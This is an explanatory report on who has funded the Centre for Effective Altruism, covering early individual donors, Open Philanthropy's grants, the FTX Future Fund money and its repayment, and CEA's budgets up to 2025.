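# Who has funded the Centre for Effective Altruism

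## What CEA is, how its accounts work, and its first donors (to 2016)

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is an Oxford-based non-profit that supports the effective altruism movement. People in the movement try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded CEA in 2011, according to its *CEA press kit*. It began as an umbrella charity that would allow two projects to hire paid staff: Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities, and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers. Within a year, the two projects had started two more charities, The Life You Can Save and Animal Charity Evaluators, which later left CEA, according to the timeline in CEA's *Our history*.

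CEA now runs the EA Global conferences, backs smaller regional ones called EAGx, funds and advises local and university groups, and hosts the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. It also runs online courses and has a community health team. In July 2025 it took over EA Funds, a set of grantmaking funds that donors pay into. In the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), its chief executive put 2025 operating costs at $21.8 million, excluding grants made by EA Funds, and core staff at 66. In 2023 staff accounted for only about a fifth of spending, and events for much of the rest.

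### Reading the accounts

CEA's finances are easy to misread, mostly because "Centre for Effective Altruism" meant two different things for years. It was the name of the organisation that ran the conferences, and also of the legal entity that contained that organisation, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can, EA Funds and an academic project called the Forethought Foundation. The Charity Commission's *Governance EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION*, an entry in the official register for England and Wales, shows that the charity registered in November 2012 as Centre for Effective Altruism is now Effective Ventures Foundation. A sister charity in the United States changed its name in the same way. Together they are known as Effective Ventures (EV), and CEA is a project inside them.

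These were separate operations in practice. After hiring new heads for Giving What We Can and EA Funds in 2020, CEA said that both now ran without supervision from its executive director, though they still answered to the same board. 80,000 Hours already worked that way, and it left EV in April 2025. When CEA announced its own departure, it allowed 12 to 24 months for the legal work. In early 2026 it was still a project of EV and hoped to leave by the middle of the year.

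This has a large effect on the numbers. ProPublica's *Effective Ventures Foundation Usa*, which reproduces figures from US tax returns, lists revenue of $21,711,453 and expenses of $10,952,005 for the American charity in 2020. CEA itself spent $6.9 million across both countries in 2021. The figures are for different years, but the bigger difference is in what they cover.

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023) shows that the US charity spent $9.8 million in 2019, of which $6.8 million was grants to other organisations and people. When the charity passes donations on in this way, which is called regranting, the money counts as both income and expenditure but doesn't pay for any of CEA's work. The three programmes described in the return are EA Funds, 80,000 Hours, and a service that batches donations to recommended charities. EA Global and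 the EA Forum are not among them. By the year to June 2022, the US charity's expenses had reached $48.5 million. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Form 990* (2023) for that year, still under the old name, lists CEA as only one of several programmes.

The British accounts are more helpful. For the year to June 2021 the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2021) divides the UK charity's spending like this:

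| Spending, year to June 2021 | £ million |
|---|---|
| Grants to other organisations and individuals | 8.4 |
| Core activities | 3.2 |
| 80,000 Hours | 2.1 |
| Forethought Foundation, excluding grants | 0.4 |
| Total | 14.1 |

The "Core activities" line comes closest to covering CEA alone, but it also includes Giving What We Can, which has no line of its own. The accounts also leave out the American charity, which the trustees did not consolidate until the following year. Calculating CEA's total from the filings therefore means adding together part of each charity's figures. It is simpler to use CEA's own published spending figures.

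The trustees wrote in the same accounts that their main source of income was donations from individuals. That is true of the charity, but we can learn little about CEA from it, because much of the income was for EA Funds or onward grants. The total includes gifts to fight malaria as well as gifts for conferences.

Dates are another source of error. The US charity moved its year-end from December to June, so its return for the period ending June 2021 covers only six months. InfluenceWatch's *Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA)*, a profile on a website that tracks non-profits, lists the $17.5 million revenue from those six months as the figure for 2021. It also lists CEA's 2021 expenses as $28 million, four times what CEA spent, although it later gives $28 million as an estimate of the annual budget as of 2022.

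Donors often pay for several years at once, so income can also arrive years before it is spent. 80,000 Hours' *Financial accounts* show income of $7.2 million in 2019 against spending of $2.4 million, then income of $1.2 million in 2021 against spending of $3.4 million. The project grew between those years even though its income fell by five-sixths.

Funders' grant lists also need careful reading, because some grants under CEA's name are for work that has little to do with conferences, groups or a forum. Open Philanthropy, for example, lists $5,318,000 for a biosecurity coworking space and $77,000 for a research assistant to one biosecurity researcher.

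### The main funders

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is CEA's largest funder. It usually recommends grants, and another organization pays them.

That body is most often Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Good Ventures supplies most of the money for the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends.

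The FTX Future Fund was the grantmaking arm of the FTX Foundation, the philanthropic side of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. It was active in 2022 until the exchange collapsed that November.

### Individual donors and the winter appeals

CEA's early funding was small and came mostly from individuals. Open Philanthropy made its first general support grant to CEA in March 2017. *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2017)* (2017), Open Philanthropy's write-up of the grant, notes that CEA had spent less than $5 million in its whole history and that most of its other funders were individual donors. According to ProPublica, CEA's American charity reported no revenue in 2013 or 2014 and assets of one dollar, then took in $672,035 in 2015 and $1.5 million in 2016.

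Those returns list Bankman-Fried from the beginning, as unpaid treasurer from 2013 to 2015, as a board member from 2016 to 2018, and as a former board member in 2019. They do not show whether he gave CEA anything in those years. The British accounts list a restricted fund named after Alameda Research, his trading firm. It was for gifts to EA Funds, mostly in cryptocurrency tokens, and not for CEA's own running costs.

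CEA raised its budget in a yearly winter appeal. By the end of 2015, more than 300 people had given to it, and its budget for 2016 was about £1.2 million, or $1.8 million. CEA was still a loose umbrella organisation, and in that winter's appeal four of its groups each had a target and made a separate case to donors. These were Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, an outreach team called EA Outreach, and a policy and research group called the Global Priorities Project. All four contributed to a central team that handled the office, legal work, finance and hiring, and this team also sought some money of its own.

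The separate targets added up to roughly £1.7 million, half a million more than the budget. CEA attributed the difference to reserves. Each project wanted about a year's costs in the bank, and nearly all the money CEA held was tied to particular projects, so a surplus in one could not cover a shortfall in another. CEA estimated that with three months' costs in a common pool, the projects could manage with about seven months' each. Donors would then need to provide less idle money for the same degree of safety.

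CEA's budget figures could confuse even a careful reader. The budget listed the Global Priorities Project at about £95,000, but the project was trying to raise more than twice that because its full budget was about £220,000. CEA's figure left out shared services and the costs that ran through the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre. Some of the money also came from outside the effective altruism movement. CEA staff guessed that 80,000 Hours had recently raised more than half its budget from outside the movement, helped by the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, and that the share for the Global Priorities Project was around 40%. They admitted that these numbers were rough.

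Some supporters objected to the size of the request. One pointed out that three of the projects planned to at least double their spending, and that the same money could save hundreds of lives through the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. CEA argued that Giving What We Can produced about £100 in donations to effective charities for every £1 it spent, after subtracting what members would have given anyway. It said the ratio would still be five to one if no member gave again.

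A sceptic reasonably objected that the hundredfold figure was implausible, and asked for evidence that did not rely on new members' guesses about what they would otherwise have given. A year later CEA reported that members had recorded $6.9 million of giving in 2015, and that by their own account 36% of it, about $2.5 million, would not have happened without CEA. That is a good return on a budget of this size, but far below the hundredfold figure, which depended on people keeping a lifetime promise for decades.

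Donors also argued about CEA's share of the movement's money. Staff compared its $1.8 million with the perhaps $50 million given by the movement as a whole, and considered it modest. One donor replied that the share looked quite different to people close to the movement, because he and another donor expected to give about half of their donations that year to organisations like CEA. If both were right, a fairly small group of committed people was paying most of these organisations' costs.

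In July 2016 the trustees merged everything except 80,000 Hours under one management, and that winter donors saw a single budget for the merged organisation. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Fundraising for 2017* put spending for 2016 at £1,332,298. Staff salaries made up about 57% of this, and EA Global ($330,130) made up about a fifth.

Organisations connected to CEA were already receiving far more money than CEA itself spent. CEA's staff had set up the Giving What We Can Trust, a separate charity that collected donations for global poverty organisations. The Trust received £1.3 million in the first nine months of 2016, about as much as CEA spent in the whole year. In November 2017 the charity that housed CEA received the Trust's funds. Open Philanthropy had also sent $1 million through CEA to Founders Pledge, a group that asks entrepreneurs to commit part of their proceeds to charity.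 CEA had raised a further £345,000 for Founders Pledge from three donors it did not name.

The new target was at least £2.5 million, with a growth plan at £5.1 million and a "stretch" plan at £7.3 million. The two larger plans included a good deal of regranting to other projects, so they overstate what CEA meant to spend on itself. *CEA is fundraising* (2016), CEA's forum post launching the appeal, attributes the increase to a change of attitude. CEA reasoned that if money given to an organisation like itself does more good than money given directly to a charity, it should look for ways to use more of it.

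CEA also stopped using the ratio of donations raised to money spent as its headline claim, explaining that moving money was now only one of its several aims. It said most of its expected value lay in a small chance that effective altruism would change how people think about doing good. This made funding CEA "a gamble", though even the bad outcome still looked decent. This argument was probably closer to what CEA's leaders believed, but it was harder for donors to check.

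One long reply to the post took this up. Its writer, who viewed CEA favourably in many ways, was astonished that the only organisation with teams devoted to growing the movement had never tried to measure how many people belonged, how many left, or what had brought them in. The writer also knew applicants to the Pareto Fellowship, CEA's summer training programme, who had found it unprofessional and drifted away. CEA conceded much of this. It answered that counting the movement had not been any one team's job before the merger and would now be a priority, but that publishing evaluations took staff time and publishing more was not always better. Its prospectus had already admitted to overly aggressive marketing for EA Global, too many projects, too little transparency, and sending donation receipts slowly. CEA had also decided not to repeat the Pareto Fellowship in the same form, because it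 had cost too much for each of its 18 fellows.

CEA did not expect its existing supporters to pay for its larger plans. It thought it could not meet its most ambitious target "unless a very large donor steps in". Open Philanthropy then gave $2.5 million in March 2017.

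## Open Philanthropy becomes the largest funder, 2017 to 2021

The March 2017 grant was larger than CEA's total spending in 2016. It was general support, so CEA could use it for any of its activities. Open Philanthropy published its reasoning that August, explaining the grant more fully than any of its general support grants to CEA over the next four years.

### The case for the 2017 grant

Open Philanthropy based much of its case for funding CEA on Giving What We Can, which was still part of CEA. By April 2017 its members had pledged about $1.4 billion. Open Philanthropy discounted this steeply, estimating at the low end that the pledges would eventually produce at least $150 million in donations to effective charities that would not have happened without CEA. CEA had spent less than $5 million in its history, so this implied a return of at least 30 to one, between the fivefold and hundredfold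 ratios CEA had offered donors in 2015. Most of the $150 million was still a forecast, since CEA had so far influenced nearly $23 million in donations.

Nick Beckstead, who led this area of grantmaking and investigated the grant, also thought CEA had drawn talented people into the movement. He believed that a large majority of the money and talent had gone to much better projects than it otherwise would have. He based this on survey answers from pledgers about what they would have done with their money, conversations with people who had joined the movement, and an assumption that when thoughtful people change their plans after hearing reasonable arguments, the change is usually for the better. That assumption isn't evidence about CEA, and the surveys and conversations depend on people's accounts of their own motives.

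Open Philanthropy had several reservations. Its staff had attended EA Global in 2015 and 2016 and thought CEA could have organised the events better and had sometimes put prestige and popularity ahead of intellectual content. Open Philanthropy also criticised CEA's public relations and "overly aggressive marketing", and had doubts about the value of its research. It expected additional money to do somewhat less good per dollar than CEA's past spending.

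### How much of the money was extra

A large grant can lead other donors to give less. Open Philanthropy planned for this. If it renewed the grant at the same size, CEA would receive $5 million over two years, and Open Philanthropy expected the money to have these effects:

| Expected effect | Amount |
|---|---|
| Increase in CEA's 2017 budget | $1.25 million |
| Increase in CEA's 2018 budget | $1.875 million |
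| Offsetting reduced fundraising from other donors, and adding to reserves for 2019 | $1.875 million |

More than a third of the money would therefore not raise CEA's spending in either year. Open Philanthropy was less worried about this than usual because most of CEA's other donors were individuals who shared its values. If they gave less to CEA, they would probably give to something else Open Philanthropy also liked.

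CEA made a similar forecast in *Announcing grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017). It estimated that the $2.5 million would leave it only $1.5 million better off that year, because some of its biggest donors would see less need to give. It also expected to pass on about half of this general support grant, through payments to local groups and a new scheme called EA Grants, which offered individuals up to £100,000 for their projects.

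Open Philanthropy planned to renew its support in 2018 with between $1.25 million and $2.5 million, while keeping its funding below 50% of CEA's total budget. That limit would be harder to keep if other donors gave less because Open Philanthropy was funding CEA, since its share of the budget would then rise.

The renewal was £2 million ($2,688,000), slightly above the planned range. That would be less than half of one year's budget only if the budget exceeded $5.4 million. Open Philanthropy did not mention the limit again in its write-ups of general grants up to 2021, and its share reached about 80% in 2023.

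### Predictions and CEA's reply

Open Philanthropy attached probabilities to what it expected from the grant:

| Prediction | Probability |
|---|---|
| Giving What We Can has fewer than 3,500 members on 1 January 2018 | 7% |
| It has 3,500 to 5,000 | 71% |
| It has 5,000 to 7,500 | 17% |
| It has more than 7,500 | 5% |
| By November 2017, CEA gives compelling evidence that handing out MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* produces a new pledge for under $2,000 | 60% |
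| The same for EAGx conferences | 30% |
| The same for standard marketing, such as online advertising | 65% |
| Beckstead judges that CEA ran EA Global better in 2017 than the year before | 70% |
| At the start of 2018, Beckstead thinks university working groups on choosing between causes are a cost-effective way to find talent, if at least three exist | 70% |
| At the start of 2018, the Open Philanthropy analyst Ajeya Cotra thinks CEA's support for student groups has improved, if she has enough evidence to judge | 75% |

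The membership forecast is the easiest to check. Giving What We Can did not pass 5,000 members until 2020, which rules out the two highest ranges. The $2,000 threshold was modest. The forecast implies about 2,500 members at the time, so $150 million is $60,000 in extra donations per member.

The last three predictions depended on the opinions of Open Philanthropy's own staff, and Beckstead was to judge two of them himself. Open Philanthropy had planned to produce a significant update every year. When it renewed the grant in 2018, it said it was now recording most updates and lessons internally and would prioritize publishing the unusually informative ones. It did not score the predictions in its write-up of the renewal.

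CEA accepted most of the criticism in a reply on the day Open Philanthropy announced the 2017 grant. It said one employee had been running its three conferences with occasional help from colleagues, and that it would hire another. It had already closed several research projects, including Giving What We Can's research on charities and its own policy work. CEA thought a new Oxford institute, the Global Priorities Institute, was a better place for foundational research.

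CEA conceded less about its marketing. It had cut advertising so much that applications to the 2017 conferences in Boston and San Francisco fell, and it now thought it had over-corrected. It said 44 people had taken the Giving What We Can pledge directly from its emails, but admitted that some might have pledged later anyway and others might have pledged too hastily.

### Beckstead's two roles

Beckstead was a trustee of CEA when he investigated the 2017 grant and its renewal the following year. CEA disclosed this in its announcements of both. Open Philanthropy named him as the investigator in both of its write-ups but did not mention that he was a trustee. CEA's *Nick Beckstead*, a staff profile from his time at Open Philanthropy, lists him as a board member of the British charity and chair of the American one.

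Beckstead was both a trustee, who had to act in the charity's interest, and the grant investigator, who had to judge whether it should get the money. He also managed two of the EA Funds, which covered much the same causes. One forum user concluded that those funds were hardly needed, since Beckstead could usually persuade Open Philanthropy to support the organisations he favoured.

Forum users argued about this kind of arrangement a few years later, when Claire Zabel, Beckstead's successor, sat on EV's board and investigated a large grant to EV. Defenders compared her to an investor who joins a company's board to monitor it, and said a funder learns more that way than from an application. They also said that she gained nothing personally and that other people at Open Philanthropy would have reviewed the grant. A critic who had worked in charities for 12 years and submitted at least 200 funding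 bids had never seen this done, and asked why a colleague could not have assessed the grant.

The defenders have a fair point about what the funder learns, but this does little for other donors, who may have treated Open Philanthropy's support as an independent check on CEA. Disclosure helped those donors only if they read both CEA's announcement and Open Philanthropy's.

### The later general grants

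Open Philanthropy made five more general grants to CEA by early 2021. Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2018)* dates the renewal to June 2018.

| Award date | Amount | Purpose | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | $2,500,000 | General support | Beckstead |
| June 2018 | $2,688,000 (£2 million) | General support | Beckstead |
| February 2019 | $2,756,250 | General support | Committee |
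| September 2019 | $1,755,921 | General support and community-building grants | Committee |
| January 2020 | $4,146,795 | General support and community-building grants | Committee |
| February 2021 | $7,500,000 | General support | Committee |
| Total | $21,346,966 | | |

These figures are awards, not yearly spending. The next general grant, in 2022, was for $26 million, more than all six together. CEA passed the community-building grants on to others, so the total overstates what it had for its own work.

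Open Philanthropy reports that two grants in January 2020 totaled $4,146,795, but Good Ventures reports $3,470,121 for what appear to be the same two grants. Neither explains the $676,674 difference. Another donor may have paid part of the larger amount, or one of the figures may be out of date.

CEA kept asking other donors for money during these years. In the forum post *CEA is Fundraising for 2019*, for example, it described its work with local groups and acknowledged past mistakes.

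### The committee that set the amounts

From 2019, a committee decided how much Open Philanthropy gave CEA. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes the members as its own staff and "trusted outside advisors" who knew the organisations concerned. It does not name the members, so outsiders could not tell whether any of them had ties to CEA.

The members read material from several grantees and met to discuss it, including how much more money each grantee could use well. Each member then voted on how to divide a fixed budget among the grantees, with the option of saving some for later, and Open Philanthropy averaged the votes. If three members voted to give an organisation $1 million, $2 million and $6 million, it would receive $3 million, although only one of them wanted to give that much. A majority vote could have ignored the third member's preference. Open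 Philanthropy chose averaging to leave room for individual judgment, because it accepts many failures in its grantmaking for the sake of a few large successes.

Open Philanthropy set up the committee partly because it had found it hard to decide how much to give each grantee as the organisations grew. It also did not think it understood them well enough to provide the oversight it wanted, "given how much of their funding we're providing". Other donors were likely to take its support as a recommendation, and it warned that individual donors sometimes assumed its investigations had gone deeper than they had.

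Open Philanthropy recorded that the committee also set the size of a $7.7 million grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy came to publish very little reasoning for its grants to CEA. In *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support and Community-Building Grants (2019)* and *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2021)*, it wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as it had in past write-ups, and that the committee had set the amount.

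The only detailed write-up of general support to CEA was from 2017, and its most measurable claim was about Giving What We Can, which was operating separately from CEA by February 2021. The argument that CEA brought in talented people still applied, but Open Philanthropy had not published a new estimate of how much that was worth.

### Money that passed through CEA

In March 2018 Open Philanthropy gave CEA's American charity $5 million for a fund controlled by Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute who also advised Open Philanthropy. That was almost twice the general support grant that year. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — New Discretionary Fund* describes the grant as an experiment to test the hypothesis that Shulman could spend his first $5 million better than Open Philanthropy could spend its last $5 million. He had suggested he might pay for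 studies of when transformative AI could arrive, or for better models of innovation in drugs and biotechnology.

EA Funds also received money through CEA:

- $500,000 for the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects that help the movement, according to Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*.
- $7,783,000 over two years for that fund and the Long-Term Future Fund to regrant, according to Longterm Wiki's *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support*, which reproduces the funder's description.

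A further $3,150,000 for EA Funds was partly for operating costs and partly for regranting, as Open Philanthropy explained.

Adding up the grants listed under CEA's name can therefore give a total that is too high or too low. Open Philanthropy's list of grants to CEA includes Shulman's $5 million, $38,350 to support *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, and about $229,000 for an incubator of longtermist projects. The list omits the $7.8 million for EA Funds and two grants, totalling $776,271, that Open Philanthropy recommended to Oxford University and CEA for an office CEA would share with three research groups.

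Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation — Event Venue* lists a $23.2 million grant, awarded in December 2021, to buy, renovate and run Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford. EV received the grant, and CEA did not buy the building.

### Why a program on catastrophic risks pays for CEA

Most of the general grants now appear under the heading Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. This program aims to increase the number of people working to prevent disasters that could endanger billions, especially pandemics and catastrophes caused by advanced AI. The effective altruism movement also includes people who care mainly about global poverty or farm animals, so it's not obvious why this program should provide most of CEA's funding.

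Claire Zabel explained the reasoning in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (2022). Her team drew on Open Philanthropy's budget for longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a major priority. She thought this work had plenty of money but too few suitable people who shared its aims, so it made sense to fund organisations that attract and support such people. Her team sometimes funded projects with other goals because they were valuable for building the movement, and she accepted that the funder's motives might then differ from those of the people doing the work.

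CEA could therefore run conferences for the whole movement while its main funder judged them mainly by how much they helped longtermist work. Zabel's evidence was that enough people in promising longtermist jobs had said that projects her team funded helped them get there. Some named the projects without prompting, which makes their answers more credible. But people already in a field can't say with much confidence whether they would have entered it anyway.

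Open Philanthropy's aim was broader at first. In 2017 it described the work as growing and empowering the effective altruism community. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* still listed effective altruism as a separate focus area. By February 2021 the stated aim was to build a community of people researching "humanity's long-run future".

Open Philanthropy's current grant pages make this shift look earlier than it was. Its page for the 2018 grant describes the purpose as building a community focused on reducing catastrophic risks, but Good Ventures' copy refers to the effective altruism community. The two versions of the January 2020 grant page differ in the same way. Open Philanthropy probably rewrote its pages when it renamed the program. It seems to have missed the page for the February 2019 grant, which it filed under "Other Areas" and which still has the old wording.

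In February 2022 Open Philanthropy explicitly divided this work between two programs. Robinson (2022), in *New Grantmaking Program*, announced a separate program for effective altruism projects that improve the health and wellbeing of people and animals now, with at least $10 million for its first year. The existing program would continue to judge grants by their value for the long-term future. The two programs could jointly fund projects that met both standards. Open Philanthropy later replaced the existing program's name, "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", with one that refers to catastrophic risks. That program's successor at Coefficient Giving, the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund, still aims, in part, to strengthen the effective altruism movement.

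The committee ended in the same month as Robinson's announcement, and the two program teams took over its work. Zabel wrote in March that her team was spending less time evaluating grants and more time creating new ones. She reasoned that, with more money available, most of what the team wanted to fund would meet its standard anyway, and that it would learn much less from assessing a grantee for the fifth time than for the first. She also thought she had asked grantees for too much information for too long, whereas in 2019 Open Philanthropy had worried that it was giving these organisations too little scrutiny.

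The program committed about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021. CEA's general grants grew by two-thirds in dollar terms between 2019 and 2021, but fell from roughly a quarter of the program's total to an eighth. By March 2022 Zabel's team had committed more than $65 million for that year, and she hoped to double its giving several more times.

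## FTX money, its return, and the rise and fall of the budget, 2022 to 2025

CEA shared in this growth. In March 2022 Open Philanthropy awarded it two general support grants totaling $26 million. Another large funder, the FTX Future Fund, had launched in February 2022 to support work on AI safety, pandemics, economic growth and several other causes, including effective altruism itself. It planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly up to $1 billion.

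The Future Fund listed a $13.94 million grant to CEA, also for general support. Kahn reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (2022) that the fund had awarded $160 million by September, so CEA's grant was almost 9% of the total.

The two funders had now promised CEA almost $40 million, nearly six times what it spent in 2021, though they may have intended the money to last several years. By August 2022, a page on the EA Forum listed total funding to CEA of $34.67 million from Open Philanthropy and nearly $14 million from the Future Fund. The Open Philanthropy figure is too low, probably because the page left out part of the 2022 money. Open Philanthropy's general grants to CEA alone came to $47 million by then.

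### Trustees with ties to the funders

Beckstead, who had investigated Open Philanthropy's first grants to CEA, now ran the Future Fund. In July 2021 he had also rejoined the board of the British charity that housed CEA, according to Effective Ventures' accounts (2022). MacAskill sat on the same board and was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. Zabel was also a member, so the board included people from both of CEA's largest funders.

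Kahn pointed out that the Future Fund gave large sums to groups close to its leaders. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, received a $15 million award, and Beckstead and MacAskill were also advisers there. Our World in Data, a research site for which Kahn mentioned no such ties, turned down the fund's offer after its trustees made their own checks. EV adopted a formal process for checking large donors' backgrounds only after FTX collapsed.

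EV knew it depended on a few big donors. It had listed the loss of major donors as a significant risk in its filings, and hoped to manage that risk with better systems and financial forecasts. But forecasts are little help when a funder disappears within a week, and EV would not have learned from them that it might have to return money it had already received.

### The collapse and the repayment

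FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's leaders resigned the same day, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants.

A bankrupt company's estate can try to recover gifts the company made while it was insolvent and use the money to repay creditors. FTX's estate made such claims against many charities. The two EV charities settled and paid it $26,786,503, which Effective Ventures described as 100% of what they had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022. The British charity paid $4,246,503 and the American one about $22.54 million. In November 2023 FTX asked a Delaware judge to approve the American settlement, as Cameron reported in *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (2023).

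The $26.8 million was for all of EV's projects, and it is unclear how much of it had gone to CEA. The best clue is a comment in a discussion started by Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. The commenter knew bankruptcy law well and had read the court motion for the American settlement. He said the money had mostly been for CEA and Longview, with $2.5 million for the Atlas Fellowship, which gave scholarships to high-school students, and about $750,000 each for the Long-Term Future Fund and Giving What We Can.

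On that reading, about $18.5 million was for CEA and Longview, although the Future Fund had awarded them a total of $28.9 million. Even if all the British charity's FTX money was for these two, they would have been about $6 million short of that total. FTX therefore probably hadn't paid at least one of the awards in full, unless Longview received some money outside EV. So we shouldn't assume that CEA received $13.94 million, and certainly not that it gave back $26.8 million.

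The commenter also suggested that the American charity might have agreed to repay all the 2022 money because it most likely had no workable defence. In return, the estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million that the charity had received in 2018 and 2019. Nearly all of this dated from 2018, more than four years before the bankruptcy, which would have made it harder to recover, and it would have been harder to show that Alameda was insolvent then. He said it was also possible that EV thought it could do better in court but didn't want to be seen fighting FTX's creditors.

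### Who paid for the settlement

The British charity seems to have still had nearly all of its FTX money when it reported the problem to the regulator in November 2022. It held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and related organisations, together worth roughly $4.2 million at the time.

The American charity's position is less clear. Effective Ventures (EV) said that every dollar it paid in the settlement came either originally from FTX or from another donor who knew about the settlement and supported this use of the money. This suggests that EV's projects had already spent some of the FTX money and that the other donor replaced it. EV did not name the donor.

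Habryka guessed that it was Open Philanthropy, which is plausible because few other funders of effective altruism could easily have provided that much. Open Philanthropy also made two general support grants to EV worth $11,425,000, and updated the amount in March 2023. But it did not link the grants to the settlement, and EV had many other new costs that year, including lawyers, finance staff and two chief executives.

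EV told donors that it would not use new donations for the settlement. It had already secured the money, so none of its projects had to contribute more. This assurance mattered to CEA, which was raising money for 2024 when news of the American settlement came out. EV normally refused to discuss the settlement before the court had approved it, but made an exception to avoid disrupting CEA's fundraising.

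EV also hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz held dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at EV, including trustees and project leaders, had known about the fraud. EV did not publish the investigation, citing confidentiality and legal privilege, so outsiders cannot use it to check how Mintz reached this conclusion or whether anyone had other reasons to distrust Bankman-Fried.

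### The Charity Commission's inquiry

The Charity Commission opened an inquiry into the British charity, which it regulates, in December 2022. Its *Charity Inquiry* (2024) concluded that the trustees had acted quickly and diligently after the collapse. They had set the FTX money aside, excluded Beckstead and MacAskill from decisions about FTX, and obtained clearance from the National Crime Agency. Such clearance protects people who handle suspect money from money-laundering charges.

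The Commission was more critical of what had happened before the collapse. Because two trustees were connected with FTX's philanthropy, it was not always clear whether they were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation. The charity had rules on conflicts of interest but did not train trustees in them. Until October 2022, a month before the collapse, it did not require new trustees to disclose possible conflicts when they joined. But the Commission found no evidence that conflicts over the FTX money had gone unmanaged or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests.

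It also found that the charity had not followed or regularly reviewed its own financial procedures as its income grew, and had no dedicated finance team until 2022. The charity's spending rose from £35.8 million to £58.3 million in the year to June 2023, according to Civil Society's *Crypto-backed charity plans closure and £17m Oxford property sale*.

These findings are fairly reassuring about the British trustees, but they cover only about a sixth of the money. The American charity received the rest, and the Commission has no authority over it. Beckstead left the British board in August 2023 and MacAskill in September. Zabel stayed until March 2024, according to Effective Ventures (2024).

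### CEA's spending and staff

CEA's spending rose more than fourfold in 2022, then fell for two years.

| Year | Spending | Core staff at year-end |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $6.9 million | 24 |
| 2022 | About $30 million | 37 |
| 2023 | $25.1 million | 34 |
| 2024 | $19 million to $20.4 million | 42 |
| 2025 | $21.8 million | 66 |

The 2022 figure is an estimate. In late 2023 CEA said its spending that year was $4.8 million to $5.8 million lower than in 2022, which would put 2022 spending at $29.9 million to $30.9 million.

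CEA's reports also imply two different spending totals for 2024. In its strategy for 2025 and 2026, CEA said it had cut spending by $5.9 million, or 24%. Subtracting this from the $25.1 million it spent in 2023 leaves about $19.2 million. A year later, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2026) described the $21.8 million it spent in 2025 as a 7% increase, which implies about $20.4 million for 2024.

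CEA gave no reason for the difference of more than $1 million. Taking over EA Funds and Trajan House, its Oxford office, explains part of the growth in 2025 but not this difference. Without them, CEA spent $20.5 million in 2025, up 0.4% on the year before, which also implies $20.4 million for 2024. CEA may have calculated the earlier figure before it had final accounts, or later added some shared costs to its 2024 total. The cut was 24% using the lower total and about 19% using the higher one.

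The staff numbers aren't fully comparable either. CEA had 29 employees at the end of 2021, but five were in an operations team that later moved to EV, so CEA uses 24 for comparisons. In 2025 it grew from 42 to 66 employees, but nine of the new employees came from EV's operations team and four from EA Funds. Without these transfers it would have grown to 53.

### What the money paid for

CEA budgeted $31.4 million for 2023, although it was spending about 20% less than planned by November. Ben West, its interim chief executive, published the budget for each team:

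| Team | 2023 budget |
|---|---|
| Events | $15.4 million |
| Groups | $6.9 million |
| Central costs, including the executive office and hiring | $4.7 million |
| Online, including the EA Forum | $2.2 million |
| Community health and special projects | $1.4 million |
| Communications | $0.9 million |

CEA budgeted $9.5 million for EA Global alone in 2023, more than its total spending two years earlier, and $3 million for the EAGx conferences. In the year to June 2023, 5,484 people attended EA Global and 5,209 attended EAGx, according to Effective Ventures (2023). If attendance was similar in calendar 2023, CEA had budgeted about $1,700 per person for EA Global and $570 for EAGx. The actual costs were probably lower, since CEA spent less than it had planned.

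Some of the growth since 2021 was a recovery from the pandemic. CEA held only one EA Global in person in 2021 and no EAGx conferences, compared with three EA Globals and nine EAGx conferences in 2023. This makes 2021 a low starting point, although CEA also spent far less before the pandemic than it did later.

About two-thirds of the groups budget was for city and national groups, and CEA passed much of this on as grants to their organisers. Under its formula, a full-time organiser could receive up to $90,000 for pay, taxes and benefits, depending on the local cost of living, and another $20,000 for events and other expenses. Some readers thought $110,000 was a lot for one organiser. CEA replied that the best candidates could often earn more elsewhere, and that the organiser's salary would be much lower than the grant. An organiser in the Netherlands with a grant of about €90,000 reported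 taking home €3,168 a month, less than in his previous four-day-a-week job.

### Sempere's criticism

CEA published this budget in a November 2023 appeal for donations. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who often writes about effective altruist organisations, replied that people should not give. He suspected that CEA still had a lot of "cruft", meaning projects that had made sense when FTX's money seemed unlimited but were no longer worth their cost.

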